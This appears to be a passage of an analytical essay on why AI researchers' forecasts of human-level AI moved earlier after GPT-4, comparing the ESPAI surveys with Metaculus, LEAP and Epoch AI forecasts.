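Another possible reason researchers barely moved after GPT-3 is that they already expected fast progress. If so, the following year still surprised them. Interpolating between the dates in Adamczewski's reanalysis puts the chance of HLMI by 2060 at about 60% in the 2023 survey, up from 50% in the 2022 survey. In the earlier example, a forecaster who was 90% confident of fast progress would have raised their estimate by only three percentage points when it came. A rise of ten points fits someone who had put the chance of slow progress at about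 one in three. Researchers may have expected steady improvement but not a system like GPT-4 so soon.

Inattention also looks less important than it might have. In the simple model used for the earlier surveys, some people halve their expected wait and the rest repeat their old answer. Under that model, about 64% of respondents would have had to halve their wait to produce the 2023 date, compared with 23% for the change between 2016 and 2022. Some of those who changed their forecasts in 2023 had probably given the question little thought before, which fits the idea that many researchers had no firm forecast in 2022 and formed or changed one when AI became hard to ignore.

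The belief that important ideas were missing is the hardest explanation to test. GPT-4 was a larger and better-trained model of a familiar kind, so it might have persuaded researchers that fewer new ideas were needed. Answers about the causes of progress give a hint of this. In 2022, the median respondent thought that halving progress in algorithms would have eliminated half of the past decade's advances, a larger share than halving funding would have. In the 2023 survey, according to the first version of Grace and colleagues' paper, algorithms were one of the two inputs whose loss would have mattered least. But many respondents seem to have misunderstood that question. Repeating the 2022 survey of language researchers would be a better test, because it asked directly whether scaling would be enough.

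### Capability, experience and public debate

At least three things changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI systems improved, most visibly with GPT-4 in March 2023. People who had only read about language models, including many researchers in other subfields, could now use one for free. And a public debate about advanced AI, helped by two widely signed open letters on its dangers and governments' first steps towards regulation, made it more respectable to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon.

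Forecasts on Metaculus suggest that better systems alone were not enough to change machine learning researchers' forecasts. Metaculus users moved their date for the harder version of general AI from 2057 to 2040 during 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Grace and colleagues cite a January 2023 review that put the date at 2039, so ChatGPT's first weeks hardly affected it. The researchers had access to much of the same evidence when they answered the 2022 survey, but they may not have connected it with HLMI until they used a chatbot or heard colleagues discussing one.

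The researchers' reports about their own work support the same conclusion. In each survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster in the second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Faster in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

The share of researchers who had seen progress in their own areas speed up was hardly higher in 2023 than in 2022, and lower than in 2016. If faster progress in those areas had led researchers to shorten their HLMI forecasts, more of them should have reported a speed-up. They were probably reacting to advances elsewhere in the field. However, the question covers several years, so one exceptional year might not change their answers.

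The public debate is a weaker explanation for the earlier date, at least if it worked by alarming people. If researchers had just accepted the message of the open letters, they should have become more worried as well as expecting HLMI sooner. But between the two surveys, the share of respondents who gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research barely changed. The debate could still have made an early date seem less eccentric without persuading anyone that AI was dangerous. Anonymous answers limit the effect of social pressure, but people's private opinions also depend on what their colleagues take seriously.

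Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who almost certainly knew about GPT-3, both publicly revised their forecasts in 2023. Hinton told The New York Times on 1 May, as he left Google, that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. The same week he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. An important reason for the change was that identical copies of a digital model can share everything each of them learns, which human brains can't do. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He said that leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take only a few years or decades.

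Bengio was reacting to what the systems could do, while Hinton's argument about copies would have been just as valid before ChatGPT. Both spoke after GPT-4's release and after the first open letter, which Bengio had signed, so we can't use their statements to separate the three causes either. Their views are also a poor guide to the average researcher's, since newspapers and politicians sought them out partly because they had changed their minds. By October, though, many respondents must have heard of their reversals. Bengio took the survey himself, as Grace and colleagues list him among the participants they thank by name.

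A survey in February 2023 would have come after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and the letters, so it could have distinguished between these causes. The October survey could do so only indirectly, for example by comparing researchers who used chatbots weekly with those who rarely did.

### Surveys since 2023

In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that she had led another ESPAI round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The FAQ was still the latest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 remains the most recent comparable figure for authors at the main machine learning conferences.

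For a study published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 50% more AI researchers than ESPAI. Grace compared only the two surveys' methods, and notes that just 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted replied and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. A difference from the ESPAI results could therefore easily come from who took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, took a different approach. In June 2025 it began *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which repeatedly questions the same computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their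 AI Timelines* (2026) explains, a system has to meet three conditions:

- It must be commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is easier to achieve than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows failures on some tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. Participants gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

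The published date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. To include it, let p be the probability by a given year, assuming agreement comes before 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when

0.8 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.625

This lies halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, at about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions. Still, it puts an easier event ten years later than the date machine learning researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI.

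This need not mean that experts' forecasts have moved later since then. The panel includes many people outside machine learning, and the question's wording adds the time it takes for a majority to agree that the system has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), summarizing the first three rounds, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists and other experts. The wording is therefore a more likely reason for the late date than the mix of professions.

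LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they changed their minds, which the ESPAI can't do because it draws a new sample each time. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, participants forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, nine months of rapid AI progress raised the average forecast only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

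The panel may still be underestimating near-term progress in software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of programming tasks that models can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

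### Do researchers still expect AI later than other groups?

Machine learning researchers expect human-level AI later than Metaculus users, the heads of AI companies and many people concerned with AI safety do, but no longer clearly later than superforecasters do.

| Group | Time of forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Forecasters studied by Epoch AI | Survey on progress in 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
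| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Non-physical work only | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | December 2026 | Harder list of tests | 2030 |

The gap between the researchers' and Metaculus users' forecasts narrowed from 20 years in 2022 to about eight in 2023, although the 2023 Metaculus figure is nine months older than the survey. Metaculus users then moved their forecast to 2031 by early 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and to April 2030 by December 2026. Without the 2024 ESPAI results, nobody can tell from the series whether machine learning researchers also moved their forecasts earlier.

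The forecasters in the second row of the table offer the best comparison with the ESPAI because they used the same definition of HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this group, who predicted AI's performance in 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and three quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 ESPAI, the typical respondent who got the fixed-probabilities form expected an even chance of HLMI within 20 years, or by 2043. That is 13 years later than the typical date in Epoch AI's group, and the definition can't explain the difference. It may partly reflect progress between the two surveys and partly who volunteers to forecast AI.
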